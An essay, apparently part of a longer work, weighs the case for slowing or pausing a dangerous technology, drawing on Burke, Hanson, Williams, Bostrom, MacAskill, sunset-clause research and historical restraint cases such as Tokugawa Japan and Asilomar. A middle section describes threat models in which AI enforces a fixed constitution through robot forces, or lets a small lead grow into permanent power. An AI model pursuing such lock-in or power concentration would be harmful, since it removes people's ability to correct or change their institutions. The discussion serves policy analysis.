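Edmund Burke made the classic case for patience in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought any one person's reason was small compared with the experience of many generations preserved in a country's institutions. An institution may be useful in ways nobody can fully describe, so reformers who start from an abstract principle can't tell what they will break. According to notes for a University of Oxford podcast (2021), conservatives of this kind value justice and freedom but doubt that anyone can work out what these require without looking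 to tradition. Burke accepted reform but preferred small steps, so that people could see the effects of each before taking the next.

This is a good reason to be careful about changing institutions that have served most people well. But age alone is weak evidence that an institution deserves trust, since it may have survived because it suited those with the power to keep it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for keeping things, which applies even when people know exactly what a change would do. Bader (2013) explains in *Finding Oneself in the Other* that Cohen thought we should be biased in favour of valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Suppose an old college is worth 100 and the bias in its favour is worth 20. A new college should then replace it only if the new one is worth more than 120. Cohen admitted that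 this was "an expensive taste", because it means giving up some value to keep particular valuable things.

Bader objects that the bias would favour the new college too, once it existed. People who were right to oppose it would then have reason to be glad they had lost. He also asks whether Cohen should have a matching bias against existing bad things, which could lead people to replace each bad thing with something slightly worse.

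Cohen's view does not protect slavery, because it covers only things of value. It is also a clearer argument for making fewer changes than for making them slowly. If the new college is worth 125, the bias gives no reason to wait forty years before building it. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues that the reason to keep things is that people are attached to them, and those attachments are painful to break. That is a better argument for slowness, because a gradual change could let people who love the old college live out their lives with it while their grandchildren become attached to the new one.

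In *Our Big Oops*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that cultures have mostly lost what used to correct their mistakes. Three hundred years ago, he writes, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly. War, famine or disease tended to destroy any that adopted harmful customs, and their neighbours took over. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single culture led by a world elite. Cultures hardly ever die now, while activists whom we treat as heroes keep changing them. Businesses still copy what works and drop what doesn't, but nothing similar corrects norms that everyone shares.

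Hanson thinks falling fertility is the clearest result. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose population doubles about every twenty years, would eventually take over. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would reach 13 billion in three centuries, but only if its birth rate stayed high and few of its children left.

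A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that it isn't clear what "maladaptation" means for values, since people use their values to decide which results they want. Hanson replied that whatever you want your descendants to achieve, you need to have descendants. That is true, but it shows only that a good culture must be able to last. The old process selected cultures for survival, and a culture can survive by treating people horribly. Hanson suggests that we may be returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less war, and many people would call those changes progress.

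Even if Hanson is right, a forty-year wait for every reform wouldn't solve the problem. If nothing corrects a culture's mistakes, slower change only means it goes wrong later. A single rule for the whole world would also leave cultures less varied than they are now. Hanson himself finds no attractive remedy, because breaking the world into many isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be terrible.

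### Reasons for hurry

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. His first argument is that nearly every past society committed such wrongs, often while believing itself civilized, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people.

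Williams's second argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we have fifteen practices, such as our prisons, our treatment of animals and how little we give to the very poor, and are 95 per cent sure that each is acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that all fifteen are acceptable is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. He thinks a full list would be much longer.

Some of the catastrophes he has in mind would harm about a million people a year. If there is an even chance that one of these is under way, and people would recognize and stop it at once without the forty-year rule, the rule would add 20 million victims on average.

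But the same arithmetic applies to reforms. If a government introduces fifteen of them, each 95 per cent likely to be right, it has probably made at least one mistake. Williams accepts that changing things at random would be as likely to do harm as good. He also points out that people can't play safe, because they may be wrong in either direction. For example, a country may fight too many foreign wars, or it may be too reluctant to fight wars that would rescue people from tyrants.

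Williams recommends learning faster and preparing to act on what we learn. He would consider asking people to live as austerely as they do in wartime to pay for science and education. He also wants societies to save money for moral emergencies. If people discovered that eating meat was a moral catastrophe, for example, about half a million American meat workers would need new jobs. And he wants societies to avoid laws that later generations will struggle to change. Williams admits that his own measures might need to be reversed.

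Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests how people might learn. Because everyone can be wrong about how to live, Mill wanted society to allow "different experiments of living", so long as they didn't harm others. Other people could then see the results and copy what worked. This allows moral change to be fast for a few volunteers, who take most of the risk, and slow for everyone else. Mill and Hanson both want variety, but Mill's approach lets people reject a failed way of life without anyone having to die from it.

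Volunteers can't test everything. Children don't choose the communities their parents join, and some effects may appear only after generations. Volunteers also can't end an injustice that other people want to continue. When a planter freed the people enslaved on his own estate, for example, those on the next estate remained enslaved.

### Slavery and sterilization

The British slave trade shows how much harm a rule of patience could do. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade "gradually", and then chose 1796 as the date. The House of Lords didn't agree, and the trade stayed legal until 1807. In those fifteen years British ships took roughly half a million more Africans into slavery.

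In December 1862 Abraham Lincoln proposed paying American states to abolish slavery by 1900, partly to spare people the upheaval of sudden change. Instead, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865. Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860. If that number had stayed the same and every state had waited until Lincoln's deadline, people would together have spent about 136 million more years in slavery.

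Abolition came only after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. In 1861, Congress had tried to prevent the war by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong, and that peace on those terms would not have been worth having.

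Burke, who drafted a plan for gradual abolition around 1780, thought reformers should learn from a society's experience. But the enslaved already knew from experience what slavery was like. Sauer observes that when we say people in the American South thought slavery was fine, we leave out the slaves and the many others who opposed it. Reformers who wait for a society to learn may be waiting for its most powerful members to accept what their victims already know.

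The forty-year rule would have done much better with eugenic sterilization. In 1907, only seven years after biologists had rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity, Indiana passed the first law allowing surgeons to sterilize people whom officials judged unfit to have children. Supporters thought such laws were humane and scientific. *To the Rescue* (1915), an article about the eugenics movement, declared, "No humanitarian endeavor has ever equalled this work of love." The movement's backers included Alexander Graham Bell and a Yale economist. Woodrow Wilson signed New Jersey's law in 1911, according to *Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities*. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927).

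*Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* reports that American states forcibly sterilized almost 70,000 people in the early twentieth century. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage girl who told her religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He didn't believe her, and the state hospital classed her as a "moron" and sterilized her.

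If Indiana had waited forty years, it would have decided in 1947, after the crimes of Nazi Germany had done much to discredit eugenics. Waiting would have spared thousands of people an operation that surgeons usually couldn't reverse. But slowness also did harm, because once the laws existed, states took decades to abandon them. Utah was still planning to sterilize a teenage boy 45 years after it sterilized the girl.

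Some people saw the danger at the time. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913) accepted much of the supposed science but warned that the operation would take away a natural right "as old as the human race". Abolition stopped people from using force against others, while sterilization laws allowed the state to use force in a new way. A society could therefore end coercion quickly but introduce it slowly, especially when it can't undo the results.

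This rule would have given the right answer in both cases, but it won't settle every dispute. Williams gives the example of abortion, where each side believes it is the one protecting people from serious harm. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has permitted about a million murders a year, but if it has none, a society that presses women to continue unwanted pregnancies is disrupting their lives for no good reason.

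### Whether wisdom can catch up with power

Williams shares Carl Sagan's worry about technology advancing faster than wisdom, and asks what would have happened if Genghis Khan had known how to build nuclear missiles. The delegates could respond by keeping their machine off while spending more on ethics, education and public debate.

However, nobody knows how to speed up moral learning reliably. Many philosophers think moral progress happens when large numbers of people notice and correct inconsistencies in their beliefs. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), Rehren and Blunden find no good evidence for this. One leading theory relies on experiments in which people judged two cases of killing one person to save five. Reading the more disturbing case first changed the average rating of the other by half a point on a seven-point scale, which is a much smaller change than going from supporting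 slavery to opposing it. Reasoning may still matter, perhaps because a few people reach better views and others copy them, a possibility that Rehren and Blunden set aside. But the delegates couldn't assume that paying for more moral philosophy would make the world wiser by a particular date.

Technology also causes some moral change. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) reports that in 1900, 6 per cent of American women had had premarital sex by the age of 19, compared with about 75 per cent a century later. Attitudes changed after behaviour did. In 1968 about 40 per cent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15 per cent of women tolerated it. By 1983 the figures were 73 and 45 per cent.

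They argue that parents and churches taught girls to be ashamed of premarital sex because a birth outside marriage could ruin a woman financially. Better contraception made pregnancy less likely, so adults had less reason to teach shame, and girls felt less of it as more of their friends had sex. An economic model built on these assumptions reproduces the rise in premarital sex, which shows that contraception could account for much of it but doesn't rule out other causes. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, also mention growing individualism and women's entry into paid work.

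Moral aims also influenced technology. The birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped pay for the research that produced the pill, because they wanted women to have more freedom. A treaty halting new medicines in 1950 would also have held back a moral reform.

Technology can also make it easier to give up a bad practice. Hopster and colleagues cite the argument that abolitionists were more persuasive because wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery, and suggest that meat grown without animals might do the same for factory farming. But technology also helped create factory farming. Antibiotics and vaccines let farmers keep huge numbers of animals, and industrial buildings hid the suffering from the public until activists began filming inside them.

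The delegates therefore can't slow all technology and expect moral learning to continue as before. Banning one dangerous machine would interfere with moral learning much less, since people would still have contraceptives, cameras and substitutes for meat. Launching the machine would be harder to separate from moral change. If it let people live for 1,400 years, they would have to reconsider marriage, inheritance and life imprisonment within a few years of one another. The pill was a much smaller change, and attitudes to premarital sex were still catching up with behaviour two decades after it arrived.

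## How slowness can become stagnation or lock-in

A treaty strong enough to hold back a machine for forty years may also be strong enough to hold it back forever, so the delegates may not be able to end a slowdown whenever they like, as they have assumed so far. The result could be stagnation, a lasting halt in technological, economic or moral progress. It could also be lock-in, where values, institutions or a distribution of power become practically impossible to change.

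Stagnation and lock-in can each happen without the other. If births fell until too few people were left to do research, technology would stop advancing, but people could go on changing their governments and religions. A dynasty that nobody could overthrow might rule for a million years while its scientists kept making discoveries.

### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom used "crunch" to mean a future in which people survive but never develop much further. In Moore's (2016) description of Bostrom's scheme, people might run out of fossil fuels and essential metals, or further inventions might be too hard to make. Another cause on Bostrom's list, a misguided world government that stops technological progress, is closer to the delegates' problem. He later called the category permanent stagnation and defined it as humanity surviving without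 ever reaching technological maturity, or roughly as much control over nature as physics allows.

*Longtermists Should Worry About AI Not Being Developed* explains why stagnation can be classed with extinction. If extinction realizes none of humanity's potential and stagnation realizes a billionth of it, both fall almost equally far short of a future that realizes half of it. This reasoning depends on the total view. On a person-affecting view the two are very different, because people in a stagnant world would still live out their ordinary lives.

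MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that a stagnant society may not be safe either. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels until they ruined the climate or ran out. A society that stopped today would still have nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer diseases, and might never develop good defences against them. The danger passes only if technology keeps advancing, much as in the growth models where people buy more safety as they get richer.

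At the delegates' background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a forty-year pause carries about a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe. Over 1,000 years the risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and over 5,000 years it is more than 99 per cent. A society could lower these risks without new technology, for instance by dismantling its nuclear weapons. If that cut the hazard to 0.01 per cent a year, the risk over 1,000 years would be about 10 per cent.

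The chance of getting stuck also makes the best launch date earlier. Suppose that each year of the pause carries a 0.2 per cent chance that it becomes permanent, and that a permanent pause is as bad as extinction. The delegates can add the two dangers, which raises the hazard of waiting from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year. By the earlier rule, they should launch after 25 years at a risk of 5.7 per cent, instead of after 46 years at a risk of 2 per cent.

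A pause might also fail to end because too few people are left to resume the work. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), MacAskill expects stagnation even if nobody chooses it, because discoveries get harder to make and people have fewer children as countries grow richer. If the number of researchers shrank by 1 per cent a year, it would fall by a third in forty years and by 87 per cent in two centuries. AI systems that can do research make this less worrying, since their numbers don't depend on the birth rate, but a ban on dangerous AI might cover some of these systems too.

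### How a pause could outlast its purpose

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause on AI could backfire. Several come from rivalry. Developers might move the work to less careful countries, armies might continue it under an exemption for national security, and governments might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A coordinated world would avoid most of these, but other problems would remain:

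- People might pause too early, decide that it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Officials might produce paperwork that slows useful products and does nothing about the real danger.
- A recession might convince people that they can gain only at one another's expense, and so cause more conflict.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends and gives people no time to adapt.
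- The machinery for enforcing the pause might push the world towards totalitarianism.
- A brief moratorium might harden into what Bostrom calls a "permaban".

He thinks the risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If one company uses its lead to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no one anywhere can continue the work.

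Bostrom also describes how people might put off the launch without ever deciding against it. A swimmer who has resolved to swim may still hesitate at the edge of cold water. Ordinary discounting would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute. People who felt the same way about the launch would postpone it each time the date arrived, sincerely intending to go ahead on the next date.

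Later generations might not even intend to resume change if they came to prefer a static world, as Hanson fears in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* on Overcoming Bias. A ban on one machine would have a weaker effect, but after eighty years hardly anyone would remember life before it. Their support would then be poor evidence that the ban was right, because most of them would never have lived without it.

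The treaty's inspectors would also have their own reasons to keep it going. Their jobs would depend on it, and governments would rely on them to report whether the danger had passed.

### Surveillance and stable tyranny

The easier the dangerous technology is to make, the more people the inspectors need to watch. In his vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that wrecks civilization by default, as nuclear weapons might have done if anyone could have made them in a kitchen. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom counts a halving of world output for more than a decade as devastation on this scale. He argues for governments with much greater global reach and surveillance powers to prevent it.

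"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" leaves open whether the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If it does, inspecting large laboratories won't be enough, and somebody may have to watch everyone. A long pause in AI development could itself create the need for such surveillance, since superintelligence might eventually run on consumer hardware, as Bostrom warns. By then it might also be too late for surveillance to work.

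The economist Bryan Caplan explained in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why such powers might never be given up. Totalitarian governments in the twentieth century softened after leaders such as Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. They also suffered when their people learned that life abroad was freer and richer. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer or richer countries to learn about. Better surveillance, genetic screening for loyalty and longer lives for leaders could also make succession less of a problem. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

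*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people's ability to flee to the hills limited how badly empires could treat them, and that communist governments had to keep their people in at gunpoint. Nobody could flee from a government that covered the whole world. This is a much stronger argument against a single world government than against a treaty between independent countries, since under a treaty people could still move between countries and compare how others lived.

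### How speed can cause lock-in

Going faster might also close off the future. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. This is broader than a definition in *What Is Lock-In?*, which counts something as locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's system of government might change many times afterwards, but its victory could still determine which futures were possible.

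MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how AI could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The rulers would train an AI with the goal of enforcing it, then put that AI in charge of robot soldiers and police. They would store copies in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The working AIs might drift from their goal as they learned, so the rulers would arrange for the original to be reloaded periodically to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

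Governments could enforce treaties in the same way. Their delegates might find this attractive, since an AI inspector wouldn't take bribes or lose interest after thirty years. But the inspector would enforce any mistake in the terms just as reliably.

Other technologies could remove the usual causes of change. Death has always limited how long a ruler can stay in power, but MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. A ruler who could design citizens to be loyal wouldn't need to spy on them. Free people might similarly choose their children's values. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advanced as older scientists died and others with better ideas replaced them. If moral progress depends on the same process, it could stop while technology continued to improve.

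Speed makes all this more dangerous because it magnifies small leads. Suppose one group is a year ahead of everyone else. If economies double every twenty years, it is 3.5 per cent richer than the others. If they double every year, it is twice as rich, and if they double every month, more than 4,000 times as rich. MacAskill expects that rapid self-improvement in AI could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage. The arrival of new weapons and ideologies within a few years would also give leaders a good excuse to claim emergency powers.

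Those powers wouldn't have to be permanent at first. A government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure itself for the next twenty, then the forty after that. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years and 5 per cent in the next twenty, with the chance continuing to halve each time the period doubles. It then has an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the government would be certain to fall eventually. Ord's civilization becomes permanently safe by the same arithmetic.

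Even a joint project that ended the race might concentrate power. MacAskill points out that whoever builds a superintelligence must decide whose orders or what constitution it follows, and that the project's own board is the obvious final authority. If the superintelligence soon did nearly all the world's work, the board could become something like a world government without anyone intending it.

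MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. Others are less sure. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his own case for this century's importance, and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". One reason for doubt is that nearly everything in human history has kept changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable while the wheel spins, but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that civilization resembles a roulette wheel.

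Crooked Timber objects that the argument requires something close to world peace, which the great powers seem unlikely to choose while climate change puts them under growing strain. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of lock-in, but it doesn't apply to the delegates' case because their treaty has already brought peace.

### What expiry dates can and can't do

The most familiar way to keep a law from becoming permanent is to give it an expiry date, or sunset clause. Prospect's *Coronavirus and Parliament* cites the US Sedition Act of 1798 as an early example of a sunset clause working. The Act made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government. It expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, so the opponents who had defeated him in the election didn't need to repeal it.

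Expiry dates have worked less well in recent security laws. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, found that they had failed to make Congress seriously reconsider the powers it granted after the attacks of September 2001. Supporters of the expiry dates misjudged how the world would change before the laws expired, and overlooked how strongly presidents shape counterterrorism policy. Berman also argues that the promise of a later review made it easier to pass sweeping laws. Temporary terms helped persuade countries to join Intelsat, and they might likewise persuade the delegates to accept surveillance they would otherwise refuse.

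Australia's intelligence service had powers to detain people and compel them to answer questions. These powers would lapse unless Parliament renewed them, and an independent monitor was reviewing them first. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016), Blackbourn and McGarrity expected, based on past experience, that neither safeguard would make much difference.

Even a scandal may not end such powers. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, recounts that misuse by people in the FBI led to calls to abolish Section 702, an American surveillance power. Its expiry date in December 2023 gave critics a chance to argue their case, but Congress extended the power to April 2024 and then renewed it again.

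Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) argues that temporary laws in general damage the political process. Evidence from American states is more encouraging. Many states have laws that close agencies or cancel regulations unless legislators renew them. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of these laws from 1963 to 2022, which separates three types that earlier research had grouped together. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes that they seem to bring economic gains when legislators believe that expiry will happen, and it recommends requiring a vote for every renewal. The delegates would find it harder to make the threat of expiry believable, however, because letting a ban on a deadly machine lapse is much more frightening than letting a licensing board close.

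### Who has to win the vote

The voting rule for renewing a temporary law may matter more than the law's expiry date. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, a minister usually renews temporary powers in British anti-terrorism law by laying an order before Parliament. Some orders need Parliament's approval, while others become law automatically unless Parliament objects. Lawmakers can also choose how many votes an extension needs and what criteria the review should use, according to JOLT Digest.

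Suppose 100 countries vote on whether to continue the delegates' ban.

| Rule | Votes that can keep the ban | Votes that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| It ends only if 75 vote to end it | 26 | 75 |
| It ends only if 51 vote to end it | 50 | 51 |
| It lapses unless 51 vote to renew it | 51 | 50 |
| It lapses unless 75 vote to renew it | 75 | 26 |

The first rule allows the veto by a small minority that Hanson fears, since 26 countries could prolong the ban forever against the wishes of the other 74. The last rule prevents this, but it lets 26 reckless countries end the ban while the machine is still deadly. A compromise is to make renewal harder over time. For example, renewal might need 51 votes after twenty years, 60 after forty and 75 after eighty, so that a short pause would be easy to keep but a very long one would need wide agreement.

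A lapsed ban would still allow anyone to launch. The delegates could prevent this by agreeing at the start on what would replace the ban. For example, if a renewal vote failed, the treaty might allow a launch only after independent tests had put the risk below 2 per cent. This would stop stubborn countries from blocking a safe machine without letting impatient ones launch a dangerous one. Bostrom warns that such safety standards may be hard to define precisely enough. That is a real difficulty, but the delegates will have to judge the machine's safety at some point under any rule, and it seems better to argue about the standard before anyone knows whom it will favour.

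### Narrow bans and divided power

A narrow ban is easier to end because fewer people come to depend on it. Bostrom gives the example of the United States and China suspending large AI training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle. The inspectors would visit only a few sites, and the ban would leave medicine, ordinary science and most uses of AI alone. It could last only until cheaper hardware made those sites unimportant. The two governments would then have to decide openly whether to extend surveillance to everyone, instead of letting the inspectors' powers grow a little each year.

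Dividing power makes it harder for anyone to take over the slowdown. MacAskill suggests that a country or coalition well ahead in AI could use its lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment, but he warns that a single leader might become an autocrat. He therefore prefers a coalition of democracies that balance one another, a fully global project, or a leading country that spreads power across several companies and has strong protections against a takeover. The delegates could divide enforcement in the same way, with separate bodies to inspect laboratories, assess the evidence and control any force used against cheats.

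If several bodies oversee a ban on a machine, they shouldn't each have a veto over ending it. If five bodies all had to agree, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing when the machine was safe, they would all agree only 33 per cent of the time. The bodies can still watch one another while a single vote decides when the ban ends.

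## Historical cases of deliberate restraint

The delegates would not be the first people to hold back something they could build or use. Earlier cases can show what made restraint possible and what ended it. It helps to ask the same questions of each case: who decided, whether rivals were pressing them, what they restrained, how long the restraint held, and what people lost or gained by it. The answers often differ from popular accounts.

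### Japan and the gun

The nearest historical match to the delegates' situation is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867 after more than a century of civil war. They defeated their last major domestic enemies in 1615 and put down a large rebellion in 1638. For about two hundred years after that, they hardly had to compete militarily with anyone. Japan had no serious civil conflict until the shogunate's last years and fought no foreign wars until the nineteenth century.

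Japan adopted guns and then gave them up for more than a century, according to *Giving Up the Gun*, the book by Dartmouth English professor Noel Perrin that made the case famous. *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, retells the story. Portuguese sailors brought two guns to Japan in 1543. By 1575 a single army could put 10,000 gunners on the battlefield, and Perrin thought that Japan soon had more and better guns than any country in Europe. But the samurai, who had spent their lives mastering the sword, hated being shot by peasants with a little training. From 1603, in Perrin's account, the government took control of gunmaking and allowed only a tiny output, until people stopped using guns. They took them up again only after Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived in 1853 and showed how weak Japan had become.

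Perrin concluded that people can control technology and need not use whatever they invent. Kirkus Reviews called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The historian Watt was less convinced, because we may learn little about other places from a closed feudal country in a long peace. He also saw no support for Perrin's claim that Japan had shown a prosperous society can do without economic growth.

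Japanese historians reject the story that Japan gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarizes their research, which shows that people of every class kept owning them. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. After the rebellion of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the next year. By one estimate, 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period.

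The government did restrict guns. In 1607 it made one town the only authorized centre of gunmaking, and it later paid the gunsmiths there a salary even when they made no guns, to keep them from selling guns secretly. But production elsewhere peaked long after the decline Perrin describes was supposed to have begun. Sakai's gunsmiths made 3,883 guns in 1653 but at most 500 a year by about 1700, partly because licensing tightened and partly because a country at peace needed few new guns.

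The way people used guns changed most. Villagers fired them to hunt or to scare boars and deer away from crops. Warriors turned shooting into a martial art and carried guns in processions. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes this as a shift from weapons of war to tools and symbols of rank. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village whose people used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal bargain in which lords and protesting villagers didn't shoot at each other. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish.

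Japan also largely stopped improving its guns. By 1643 the Japanese knew about the flintlock, which fired without a burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it remained a curiosity. With no enemy to defeat, neither warriors nor farmers had much reason to replace the old design.

This account is more useful to the delegates than Perrin's. The end of military competition slowed a dangerous technology for two centuries, but mainly by removing the demand for better weapons. The case is much weaker evidence that people will give up something they still want. The delegates' machine would cure diseases, so people would still want it after the race ended.

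The peace also had drawbacks. The shoguns made lords leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages, and kept most people out of the ruling class. When foreign warships came, Japan had to rearm in a hurry, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years. A worldwide treaty would leave no outside power to threaten the countries that slowed down. That removes the danger that ended Japan's restraint, but also the pressure that might end a slowdown that had gone on too long.

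### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven fleets through Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. Each carried more than 20,000 people. Popular histories often present the end of the voyages as a decision to withdraw from the outside world.

The decision to stop the voyages was mostly about money and power at court. The Yongle Emperor was also building a new capital, extending the Grand Canal and fighting the Mongols. He put eunuchs loyal to him in charge of the fleets and the goods they brought home. His officials had to fund each voyage but did not control the income, and they feared that he would pay for other projects in the same way. To cover the emperor's spending, the government printed money and demanded more taxes and labour.

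Officials got a chance to object to the voyages in 1421, when lightning burned down three new palace halls and the emperor, fearing that the fire was a warning from Heaven, asked for criticism. He suspended the voyages, but ordered another in 1424. He died that year, and his son cancelled them. His grandson revived them in 1430, soon after the death of the finance minister who had opposed them most strongly. No more voyages were sent after an eight-year-old came to the throne in 1435. The officials who governed for him abolished the naval posts, broke up or converted the seagoing ships and stopped making goods for export.

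China had no naval rival to fear at the time. Its main enemy was on its northern border, which gave officials another reason to spend the money elsewhere. They restrained a government programme rather than shipbuilding or sailing in general, although the skills needed for such large ships faded once nobody was ordering any.

Ending the voyages saved no one from a dangerous technology, and what China lost by it is hard to say. The fleets followed known trade routes and carried envoys and gifts, so there is little reason to think they were about to explore further and reach Europe or America. Ending the voyages also saved a good deal of money in the short run. The more useful lesson is that restraint lasts longer when it is hard to reverse. Each new emperor could undo the last decision until officials destroyed the ships and offices, and after that nobody had to keep winning the argument. The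 delegates could make their ban last in the same way by dismantling the machine, but that would also make it much harder to launch if it turned out to be safe.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and Berg put off the experiment after other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

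In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until people had assessed the dangers better or found ways to contain them. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss the dangers and how to contain them.

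About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes, were to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, and it began to relax them within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated.

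The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists seem to have kept to it. They were competing for discoveries, and soon for money, but they worked in a small field where publishing a forbidden experiment without being caught would have been hard. Governments were less constrained. The Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in biological weapons at about the same time, and the conference deliberately left weapons off its agenda.

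The limits on gene cloning probably did little harm to medicine. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a high-security laboratory. But another group got bacteria to make human insulin the same year, and patients could buy it from 1982.

It is harder to say what harm the pause prevented. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, but most of the feared experiments turned out to be much safer than expected, so there might have been no disaster without the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. That doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because in 1974 nobody knew how dangerous the work was, and a few months' delay was a small sacrifice for finding out how to do it more safely. The case was unusually favourable, though, because the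 danger was uncertain, few people could cause it, and most of them wanted to get back to work.

### Editing human embryos

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants. CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such changes much easier from 2012. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had shown that it was safe and effective enough and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They said laboratory research could continue.

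He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, ignored this. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but washing the sperm was already a simple way to stop fathers from infecting their children. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation that protects some people, and the girls' cells may not all carry the same changes. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

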